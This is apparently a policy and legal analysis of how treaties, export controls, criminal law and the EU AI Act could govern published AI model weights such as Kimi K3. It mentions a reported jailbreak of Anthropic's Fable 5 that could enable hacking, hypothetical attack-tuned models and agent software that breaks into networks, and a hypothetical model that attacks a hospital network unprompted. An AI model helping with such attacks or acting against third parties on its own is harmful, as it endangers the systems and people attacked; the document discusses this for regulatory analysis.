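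The members still reach consensus on some changes. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. These were mostly technical adjustments to existing controls. An entry for weights would be far more contentious because it would restrict a product that several members want their companies to give away. The next plenary meeting is due in December 2026.

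Like-minded states have responded to the vetoes with lists of their own. The EU's list normally follows decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups, and the European Commission has little power to add items independently. In September 2025, however, the Commission added certain blocked items after EU countries that belong to the Arrangement had committed themselves to controlling them in the same way. These items include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* calls this the first time that the EU list included emerging technologies on which the groups had not agreed. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. The additions summarised in *Check your material master* (2026), by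 the trade-software company AEB, are mainly equipment, materials and electronic components, and none covers model weights.

States could use the same method to adopt a common control on weights without Russia's consent, if they also limited the public-domain exemption in their own rules. But the Commission has warned that when national lists differ, an exporter can move an item to an EU country that does not control it and ship it from there. This weakness would be more serious for weights than for chipmaking equipment, because an exporter still has to find a buyer for each machine and deliver it, while a single upload from one permissive country would make the weights available worldwide.

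### How far the comparison with encryption holds

Unlike the goods that CoCom controlled, weights and encryption code can be copied at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. In 1987 US analysts found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. The breach was serious, but the Soviets received a limited number of machines and would have needed another sale to get more. An American official estimated in 1978 that controls had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years in electronics. Controls on goods can therefore cause delay even when they are imperfect, but a control on weights can delay little after the first public release.

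The main difference between encryption code and model weights is the cost of producing them independently. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Once the State Department had cleared Bernstein's paper, a competent programmer abroad could have read it and written a version of the code. A detailed paper about K3 would not let a reader reproduce the model, because few organisations can afford to train a comparable one. Printing K3's weights would also be impractical, because at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page they would fill about a billion pages.

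Governments can therefore act earlier than they could with encryption, by controlling the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule from November, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule is meant to keep those companies from training advanced models on American chips they rent abroad. Governments had no comparable hardware to restrict for encryption, because any home computer could run the tools needed to write it.

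However, Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that chip controls bring limited benefits and that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Moonshot published K3 even though the US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chip controls also do nothing about weights that are already public. Because fine-tuning is cheap, derived models are almost as hard to control as encryption code was.

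A notice requirement is more promising for new models than it was for encryption, because there are few enough leading developers that a regulator could examine each notice instead of just filing it. But the notice would have to arrive well before publication, whereas the encryption rule let a developer send it while the files were uploading.

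## Hacking tools and weapons materials: treaties that make states punish sharing and possession

Export controls apply when something leaves a country, so they do not cover a person who downloads weights and keeps them. But two cybercrime conventions require states to punish people for sharing or possessing hacking tools, and a UN Security Council resolution requires the same for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. None of the three mentions AI models, though the United Kingdom has passed a law against possessing one kind of AI model.

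### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states separate from the EU, drew up the Convention on Cybercrime and opened it for signature in Budapest in 2001. Countries outside Europe can join the convention by invitation. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026 and 13 more countries with invitations to join, including Kenya, Mexico and South Korea. The United States and France are parties, but China is not.

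Articles 2 to 5 of the Convention on Cybercrime oblige each party to criminalise breaking into a computer system, intercepting private transmissions, damaging or altering data, and seriously hindering a system's operation. Article 6 deals with the tools for these attacks. The explanatory report, reprinted with the treaty in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), says that criminals' demand for such tools can create a black market, so the law should step in before anyone uses the tools.

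Article 6 covers devices and computer programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the four attacks. It also covers passwords and access codes, whatever their original purpose. Each party must make it a crime to produce, sell, import or distribute these items, to procure them for use, or to otherwise make them available. Making them available includes putting them online for others and compiling links that help people find them. The article treats possession as a separate offence.

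These acts are criminal only if the person acts intentionally, "without right" and with the specific intent that someone use the item for one of the attacks. Suspecting that a stranger might misuse a program is not enough. Paragraph 2 rules out liability if the purpose is not criminal, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

Judges must be able to impose prison sentences. A company is also liable if one of its leaders commits the offence for its benefit, or if a leader's poor supervision lets an employee do so.

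Because producing, possessing and distributing a hacking tool are all offences, police can act before the tool reaches the public. A similar rule for model weights would let police act before publication, which is a considerable advantage because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

Reservations weaken Article 6. A party may require that someone hold several items before possession becomes a crime. It may also decline to apply almost the whole article, as long as it punishes people who sell, distribute or make available passwords and access codes. A country can therefore join the convention and still let people make, publish and keep hacking programs.

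### The primary-purpose test applied to two models

The drafters debated at length how closely a tool had to be tied to crime, and compromised by having Article 6 cover tools designed "primarily" for committing offences. Prosecutors could rarely have proved a case if the tool had to be designed exclusively for offences, and guilt would have depended on intent alone if the article had covered every tool a criminal might use. The word "primarily" sets an objective test of what the tool is for, which should exclude most dual-use devices, according to the explanatory report.

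Suppose a criminal group downloads Kimi K3, fine-tunes it on thousands of working attacks, and sells the result on a forum as a tool for breaking into company networks. The table compares the group's legal position with Moonshot's.

| Element of Article 6 | Moonshot publishes K3 | The group sells its derived model |
|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose | Writing, programming and analysis, with hacking ability as a by-product | Attacks, because the group adapted the model for them |
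| Act | Making available | Production, possession and sale |
| Intent | Moonshot may foresee misuse but does not aim at it | The advertisement is evidence that the group wants buyers to attack |
| Authorised testing or protection | Moonshot does not need the exception | No owner of a target network has agreed |
| Result | No offence | An offence by the group, and by any buyer who keeps the model to carry out attacks |

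The article covers fine-tuning because it includes the words "or adapted". The group changed K3 for a criminal purpose, even though it did not design the model. Moonshot would not be an accomplice either, because the convention punishes aiding and abetting only when the helper intends the crime.

This result does not depend on how capable the model is. A successor to K3 that completed every simulated attack, instead of one in ten, would still fall outside Article 6 if its developer had built it for general work. The Article 6 test therefore cannot replace a training compute threshold or a capability test, which identify models by what they might do, whoever uses them.

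Article 6 also does not cover someone who downloads the unmodified K3 to attack a hospital. The attack would be a crime under Articles 2 to 5, but possessing the model would not be, because K3 is not primarily an attack tool. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they focused on the software around the model. A program that instructs K3 to scan a network, pick a target and break in could easily be a tool designed primarily for offences.

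Some derived models are hard to classify. Criminals want models that don't refuse requests, but so do people who write fiction, ask medical questions or analyse malicious code. A court would probably find that such a model's primary purpose is not criminal. A model fine-tuned to find weaknesses for a security company might have the same training data as the criminal group's model and nearly the same weights, in which case only evidence of purpose and intent would distinguish them.

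It is also unclear whether weights are a "device, including a computer program", because, as with the Wassenaar list, a file of numbers may not count as a program. A court could treat the weights and the software that runs them as one device, but a new treaty should name weights explicitly.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime follows Article 6 closely. It has the same primary-purpose test, intent requirement, exception for authorised testing and broad right of reservation, but it adds obtaining a tool to the list of punishable acts. Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, shows that Azerbaijan has already used the right of reservation. Azerbaijan will treat minor cases as lesser violations unless they cause serious harm, in which case it will prosecute them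 as crimes. Selling or distributing passwords remains a crime there in all cases.

The convention is not yet in force. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In July 2026 the United Nations counted 79 signatories but only three parties: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. India, Norway and three other states signed in late September, according to Overheid.nl, but signing does not oblige a state to criminalise anything.

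China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have signed. The United States had not signed by July. If China ratified, all three leading countries in open-weight development would be bound by almost the same article, through one or both of the cybercrime conventions, subject to any reservations each had made.

The convention could also eventually reach further than Budapest, because its members will be able to amend it or add protocols, which could cover AI models. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, a digital-rights organisation's guide to the negotiations, reports that in January 2026 several states opposed letting civil society attend the members' conference. If civil society is excluded, independent security researchers might have little say over the wording of any changes.

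The same guide says that members will have to cooperate only on serious crimes, which carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that creates a possession offence with a lower maximum could not count on foreign help in gathering evidence.

### A British offence of possessing a model

The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains the clearest example of a ban on possessing certain AI models. Offenders take an ordinary open image generator and fine-tune it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Before the Act, abuse images were illegal in Britain but the fine-tuned models were not. A government factsheet on the Act describes a web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, that linked to models made to imitate 128 named victims.

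Section 72 creates the offence for England and Wales. It forbids making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images" (CSA means child sexual abuse), and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The Act defines "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence clearly covers weights and hosted access. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both.

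The defendant has to prove any defence. Someone who received the model without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was has a defence to possession and supply. Work to prevent, detect or investigate crime is exempt, as are the functions of the intelligence agencies and the online safety work of the regulator Ofcom.

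A company that stores a user's files commits no offence if it did not know what they were and removes them promptly once it finds out. A model repository would therefore have to respond to reports but would not have to search every upload. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, so a British publisher could not avoid it by uploading from another country.

The image-generator offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it and its counterparts for Scotland and Northern Ireland as prospective. The Act became law on 29 April, but most of it starts only when ministers set a date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only some provisions began on 29 June.

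Related offences cover "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) is guidance for police on enforcing them. As the title indicates, these offences are aimed at people who make or supply the tools.

The British offence is stricter than Article 6 because prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant meant to produce any images. It therefore covers a person who knowingly keeps such a model but never runs it. Parliament could leave out that requirement because the images are themselves illegal, so a model made to produce them has almost no lawful use. Most attack tools do have lawful uses, since security staff use many of the same programs as criminals.

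The Act also leaves out the word "primarily". The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse images. That is a fair reading of "made or adapted for use" for the developer of a general image generator. But the factsheet does not bind courts, and it is less clear how a court would treat a model that someone adapted for legal pornography and that also readily produces abuse images.

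### Possession offences and security research

The main objection to possession offences is that they deter security researchers, who make systems safer. These researchers write attack code to prove that a flaw is real, collect criminals' tools to study them, and share both. A model tuned for attacks looks the same on a researcher's computer as on a criminal's. Even a researcher who would be acquitted may lose equipment, money and a year of work to an investigation, so many will choose a different subject.

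Germany's experience gives the objection some support. After it adopted an offence based on Article 6 in 2007, some developers took their security tools offline or moved them to other countries. The Federal Constitutional Court cleared up much of the uncertainty two years later, when it held that the offence does not cover a dual-use program merely because it is suitable for crime.

The usual reply is that intent and authorisation protect honest researchers. This is a good answer about who should be convicted, but it does little to reassure a researcher who fears a search warrant. Under Article 6, the prosecution has to prove that the person wanted someone to commit an attack. Authorised testing is only one example of a lawful purpose, so an honest researcher who studies attack-tuned models without anyone's permission is still not guilty.

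The reply is weaker for the British offence, because the defendant carries the burden of proof. Parliament partly addressed this with a power, described in the factsheet, for ministers to authorise suitable organisations to possess the forbidden models for purposes such as testing what they can do. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* presents the testing of safeguards as a way to prevent models from producing such images. Authorisation suits established companies and charities, but an independent researcher or a volunteer may never receive it.

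For models tuned for attacks, Article 6 therefore seems a better template than the British offence. Defenders need models that will work with attack code, as Hugging Face's staff found in July when commercial models refused to analyse a break-in. A rule that punished possession even without criminal intent would affect defenders first, because they are easier to find than attackers.

### Resolution 1540

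The cybercrime conventions bind only states that join them, but Security Council Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, binds every UN member without ratification because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The vote, in 2004, was unanimous. The public had recently learned that a network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and existing treaties contained little about private sellers.

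The resolution gives states three main duties. They must not support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using such weapons, and these laws must cover attempts, assistance and financing. They must also control related materials by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports.

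Related materials include physical substances, equipment and technology, but only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers them. Weights could come under the resolution if a state listed them as technology useful for making, say, biological weapons. Even without a listing, knowingly giving terrorists a model tuned for that purpose would be helping them to develop a weapon, and every state must already forbid such help.

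A committee of the fifteen Council members oversees the resolution, with a small group of experts. The committee has no inspectors. States send it reports on their laws, and the experts enter the measures in a table for each country, adding information from public sources. The committee also connects states that need help drafting laws or guarding materials with states that offer it. The resolution sets no penalty for failing to report or legislate, though the Council can always take further action. The committee's current mandate runs until November 2032.

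Most of what is known about compliance comes from these tables. All but a handful of the UN's 193 members have submitted at least one report, a high figure for this kind of obligation. The committee's reviews have found that the number of recorded laws has grown steadily, and that the largest gaps are in securing materials, especially biological ones. But the tables record which laws exist and contain little information about whether anyone enforces them, and the committee itself states that they do not measure compliance.

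A similar resolution on weights would bind even countries that stay out of every treaty, so it is an attractive way to deal with publication havens. One difficulty is political. Resolution 1540 restricted private groups that all five permanent members feared, and it left the members' arsenals alone. A resolution on weights would restrict companies that China, France and the United States want to promote, and any of the three could veto it. They might accept one limited to models adapted for making weapons, because no respectable company publishes those.

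Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under the lawful authority of a state. If a resolution on weights used the same definition, a government could arguably exempt a company from the ban by licensing it to publish.

Possession of weights would also be hard to detect. Enriched uranium is scarce, guards can count it, and border officers can pick up its radiation, whereas a copy of K3 looks like any other large file. The British Act comes closer to what enforcement would need. Border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying abuse images can require the traveller to unlock a device, and then scan it in about 15 seconds against a police database of known files. A similar scan could recognise an exact copy of a banned model, but not a fine-tuned one. Police would more often find illegal weights when they searched a suspect's computer after another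 crime.

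## The United States: controls that stop at published weights

American export rules can require a licence before a company sends closed weights abroad, but they do not apply to weights that anyone can download. The US government therefore has more power over models that stay on a developer's servers than over open-weight models like Kimi K3. In June 2026 it used that power against Anthropic, an American developer, which responded by switching off two of its models worldwide.

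### The "published" exclusion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian and dual-use items but stop applying to most technology and software once they are public. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, an item is "published" when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough. The provision's wording closely resembles the Wassenaar definition of "in the public domain".

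The provision has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains controlled, a remnant of the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged. Files posted online also remain controlled if they are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun. The gun exception is the better model for weights because it controls public files based on what they enable users to do. Commerce could write a similar exception for weights above some threshold.

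### Item 4E091

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the first American export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added item 4E091 to the control list. The item covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, counting any fine-tuning. Sending these weights to any other country would require a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse except for 18 partners, such as France and Japan. Companies based in those places could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The item also applied to closed models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

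The table shows what the rule would have required of an American developer whose model was trained using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was more capable than any open-weight model.

| How the developer provides the model | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hosted access for customers abroad | Nothing new |
| Weights sent to a French company | No licence if the company meets the security conditions |
| Weights sent to a Brazilian company | A licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse |
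| Gated download that forbids sharing | The same as for weights sent privately |
| Weights published for anyone | Nothing |

The Bureau gave several reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", because small companies and independent researchers can use open weights without negotiating with a developer.

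The exclusion extended to some derived models. A company could download published weights, train them further and keep the result closed. The result stayed exempt if the extra training used no more than

max(2 × 10²⁵, 0.25 × B)

operations, where B is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The two limits are equal when B is 8 × 10²⁵. If B were 2 × 10²⁶, the company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

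B also set a minimum for the whole control. A closed model trained with fewer than B operations needed no licence, since a hostile state would gain nothing by stealing a model weaker than one it could download. Once B passed 10²⁶, every stronger open release would have exempted more closed models from the American control, including a release by Moonshot in Beijing.

*The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open development uncontrolled. Oddly, the exclusion meant that a developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian company could lawfully have given them to the whole world. Few companies would give away a valuable model to avoid a licence, so this mattered mainly for those that wanted to publish anyway. The Bureau also argued that controls on models already available from foreign sources would be ineffective. That justifies exempting weights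 that are already online, but not the first publication of a model that nobody else has. Only the Bureau's argument about benefits applies to that case, and it said it would keep monitoring the risks.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Bureau would not enforce the rule in the meantime, so 4E091 never took practical effect.

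### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, soon after Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them. Amazon's chief executive had passed on to officials an Amazon researcher's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropics Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the jailbreak might have let attackers use Fable 5 for hacking.

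According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the danger in detail. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

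The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau inform an exporter that specific transactions need a licence. Such an "is informed" letter binds its recipient without a public rule. But section 744.22 concerns foreign military-intelligence users, so it is an awkward basis for excluding every foreigner. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

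It is also unclear whether the order concerned exports at all. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The weights stay on the company's servers, and only text crosses the border. The text may be an export if it contains controlled technical information, but most replies do not. The government's best argument is the practical one that a foreign user can have the model write attack code without holding the weights. Yet the January 2025 rule had imposed no new restrictions on hosted access and had presented it as a way to share advanced models while protecting the weights.

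Downloading open weights from abroad plainly transfers the model, but the "published" exclusion exempts the transfer from the regulations. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights before 12 June, Commerce could have ordered it to close its own service, but the order would not have affected copies of the weights.

About two weeks after the order, Commerce eased it for Mythos. More than 100 American institutions regained access to the model while Fable remained unavailable, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Commerce then lifted the controls on both models, according to Modern Action's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. The government had reversed the ban on Fable by 1 July, without resolving whether access is an export.

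*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order led foreign customers to distrust American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model a day later, and a Japanese developer advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. This is plausible for the advertising, but Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order. The episode is better evidence that a sudden shutdown gives open-weight developers a selling point than that it leads them to make more models.

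### Measures against Chinese open models

The K3 announcement in July moved the dispute from American closed models to Chinese open ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Uren also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

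**The Entity List** names foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips, but it would not forbid Americans to download K3, because the list restricts only what goes to the company. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its former name Zhipu, and has published GLM-5.2 since then.

**Sanctions** would go further, since they could forbid Americans, including the large hosts that need Moonshot's agreement, to do business with the company. They would be harder to apply to firms that only use K3 internally. The main sanctions statute also exempts "informational materials", and a court might have to decide whether weights qualify.

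**Liability for hosts**, which Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes as part of the July debate, would make companies liable for offering Chinese models. This could sharply reduce American use of K3, which few users can run on their own equipment, but it would matter less for small models. It would not affect hosts in Singapore or the Netherlands unless those countries adopted the same rule.

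**A public warning** was the mildest measure. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

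If the American official is right, the best time to act is before training, when an American company can still close the accounts that a competitor uses to collect outputs. Once the competitor has published its weights, proving that it distilled the model illegitimately would not undo the release.

By early December 2026 the government had issued the warning and, in November, the rule on chips for foreign data centres. It does not appear to have put Moonshot on the Entity List, imposed sanctions on it or made hosts liable.

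### Whether risk reviews should cover open models

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded to the July threats with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia had a commercial reason to sign, since running open models requires chips.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has different interests. Its June statement supports letting the government block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The statement does not mention open weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding pre-release tests in an essay the same month.

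The main argument against American restrictions is that users would switch to Chinese models. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China, because most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train their own models and will build on whatever open models are available. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers choose among many suppliers, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, but it does show that switching is easy for the customers most likely to consider it.

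Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that miss their aims and recognise that the firms providing access are often best placed to act. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) still sees a use for export controls if they apply at the right chokepoints.

Others reject a ban but want open models to face the same duties as closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the industry campaign "overshot its mark". It says that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their ordinary use creates foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce to acceptable levels. The argument about switching is much weaker against this position, because a review that delayed a safe model by a few weeks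 would give users little reason to leave, though one that blocked many models might.

The administration has so far sided with the exemption. In early June President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary testing of advanced models before release. When officials previewed it to companies on 4 August, it exempted open-weight models, but they were considering including them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the final version apparently exempts them too. The White House decided not to publish the text, and in October *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers as an open question. A developer planning an open release therefore cannot look up whether the government expects to see the model first.

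### Free speech and licences to publish

Any mandatory review before publication would face a First Amendment challenge. If publishing weights is speech and the government restricts it because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means. If the government instead regulates what the weights do, it has to meet an easier test, like the one the Sixth Circuit applied to source code in Junger v. Daley.

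Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues for the easier test or none at all, because weights, unlike source code, work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies similar reasoning to a bill that would restrict weights only when the developer cannot certify that the model is reasonably safe. Such a bill would target dangerous abilities, and courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of this type, even on source code.

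Supporters of strict scrutiny could reply that developers train language models on speech and that the weights reflect statistical patterns in it, as an essay in Lawfare explains. This shows that speech went into the weights, but not that publishing them communicates an idea. Their case would be stronger for a researcher who publishes altered weights to demonstrate a finding, but a court could protect that researcher and still allow a safety review of K3.

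Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

- The licensing body must decide within a short, fixed period.
- If it wants to forbid publication, it must go to court and prove its case.
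- The court must rule promptly.

A fixed deadline is realistic for testing. The British and American institutes published their results on K3 a week after its announcement, though a full safety review would take longer. The other two protections would require a new statute, because the 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. The law would also have to specify clearly when developers need a licence. A compute threshold is clearer than a phrase such as "dangerous model", though it is a poorer measure of risk.

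These protections would mostly benefit American publishers. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot, operating from Beijing, could not rely on them. But Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, and an American host or researcher could invoke that right to challenge a ban on downloading K3.

### Three proposals in Congress

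As of 4 December 2026, none of the three major proposals from members of Congress to regulate the most advanced models had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news site Transformer. None would override stronger state laws. For an open release, the most important difference between them is whether the developer has to wait for the government before publishing.

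Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. For open weights this would amount to a licence to publish, so the bill fits the problem best but is also the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but for open weights this would help only if the regulator knew of the planned release and finished its evaluation before the weights were published.

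The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model long before its release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could be a greater risk for developers who publish weights, because they cannot monitor the copies or switch them off. If a stranger fine-tuned a published model and it then broke into a hospital's network without instructions to do so, a court would have to decide whether the model was still the original developer's. If the court decided that it was, many companies would probably stop publishing their most capable weights.

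Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, and at that pace it could publish five more models before the Act took full effect. All three proposals would be much easier to enforce against Meta than against Moonshot. If a company in Beijing published without approval, American regulators could act against hosts and users in the United States, but they would have to rely on Chinese law to stop the upload.

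## The European Union: binding rules for open models in 27 countries

The European Union's AI Act is already binding, while the American bills are still before Congress. The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the market in the EU's 27 member states, including Moonshot in Beijing and Mistral in Paris. The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers do not need approval to publish weights. The Act gives most open-source models lighter duties, but not the most advanced ones.

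### Duties for open and closed models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as models that can only transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

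The duties fall on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name, whether free or for payment. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as supplying it. When Moonshot uploads Kimi K3 to Hugging Face, the provider is Moonshot, not Hugging Face. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a model may fall outside the Act.

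| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
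| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The Act exempts open-source models from the first three duties because they support research and because published weights and documentation already make them fairly transparent. It still requires a copyright policy and the summary because weights reveal little about the training data.

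To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, a description of its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code and a full description of the data. But many company licences would still fail, because a model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires large users to get an extra licence.

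The developer also may not charge for the model, even if only companies or users above a certain size have to pay. Collecting users' personal data counts as charging, unless the developer needs it strictly for security. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version. It may also verify users' identities and forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

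K3 probably fails these conditions, because large companies that sell access to language models need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Its predecessor K2 was more likely to meet them, because its licence added only a rule about displaying the model's name, and the Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer.

### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

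A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Since developers reserve computing power before they train, the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run begins. By the usual formula, a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so its developer should notify the Commission before training starts. That would give the regulator months of notice, whereas Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model.

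The developer of a distilled model counts the compute used for its own training and, if the training examples are not public, the compute used to generate them. It does not have to count the compute used to train the original model. A model distilled from one with systemic risk can therefore stay far below the threshold while keeping many of the original's abilities, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

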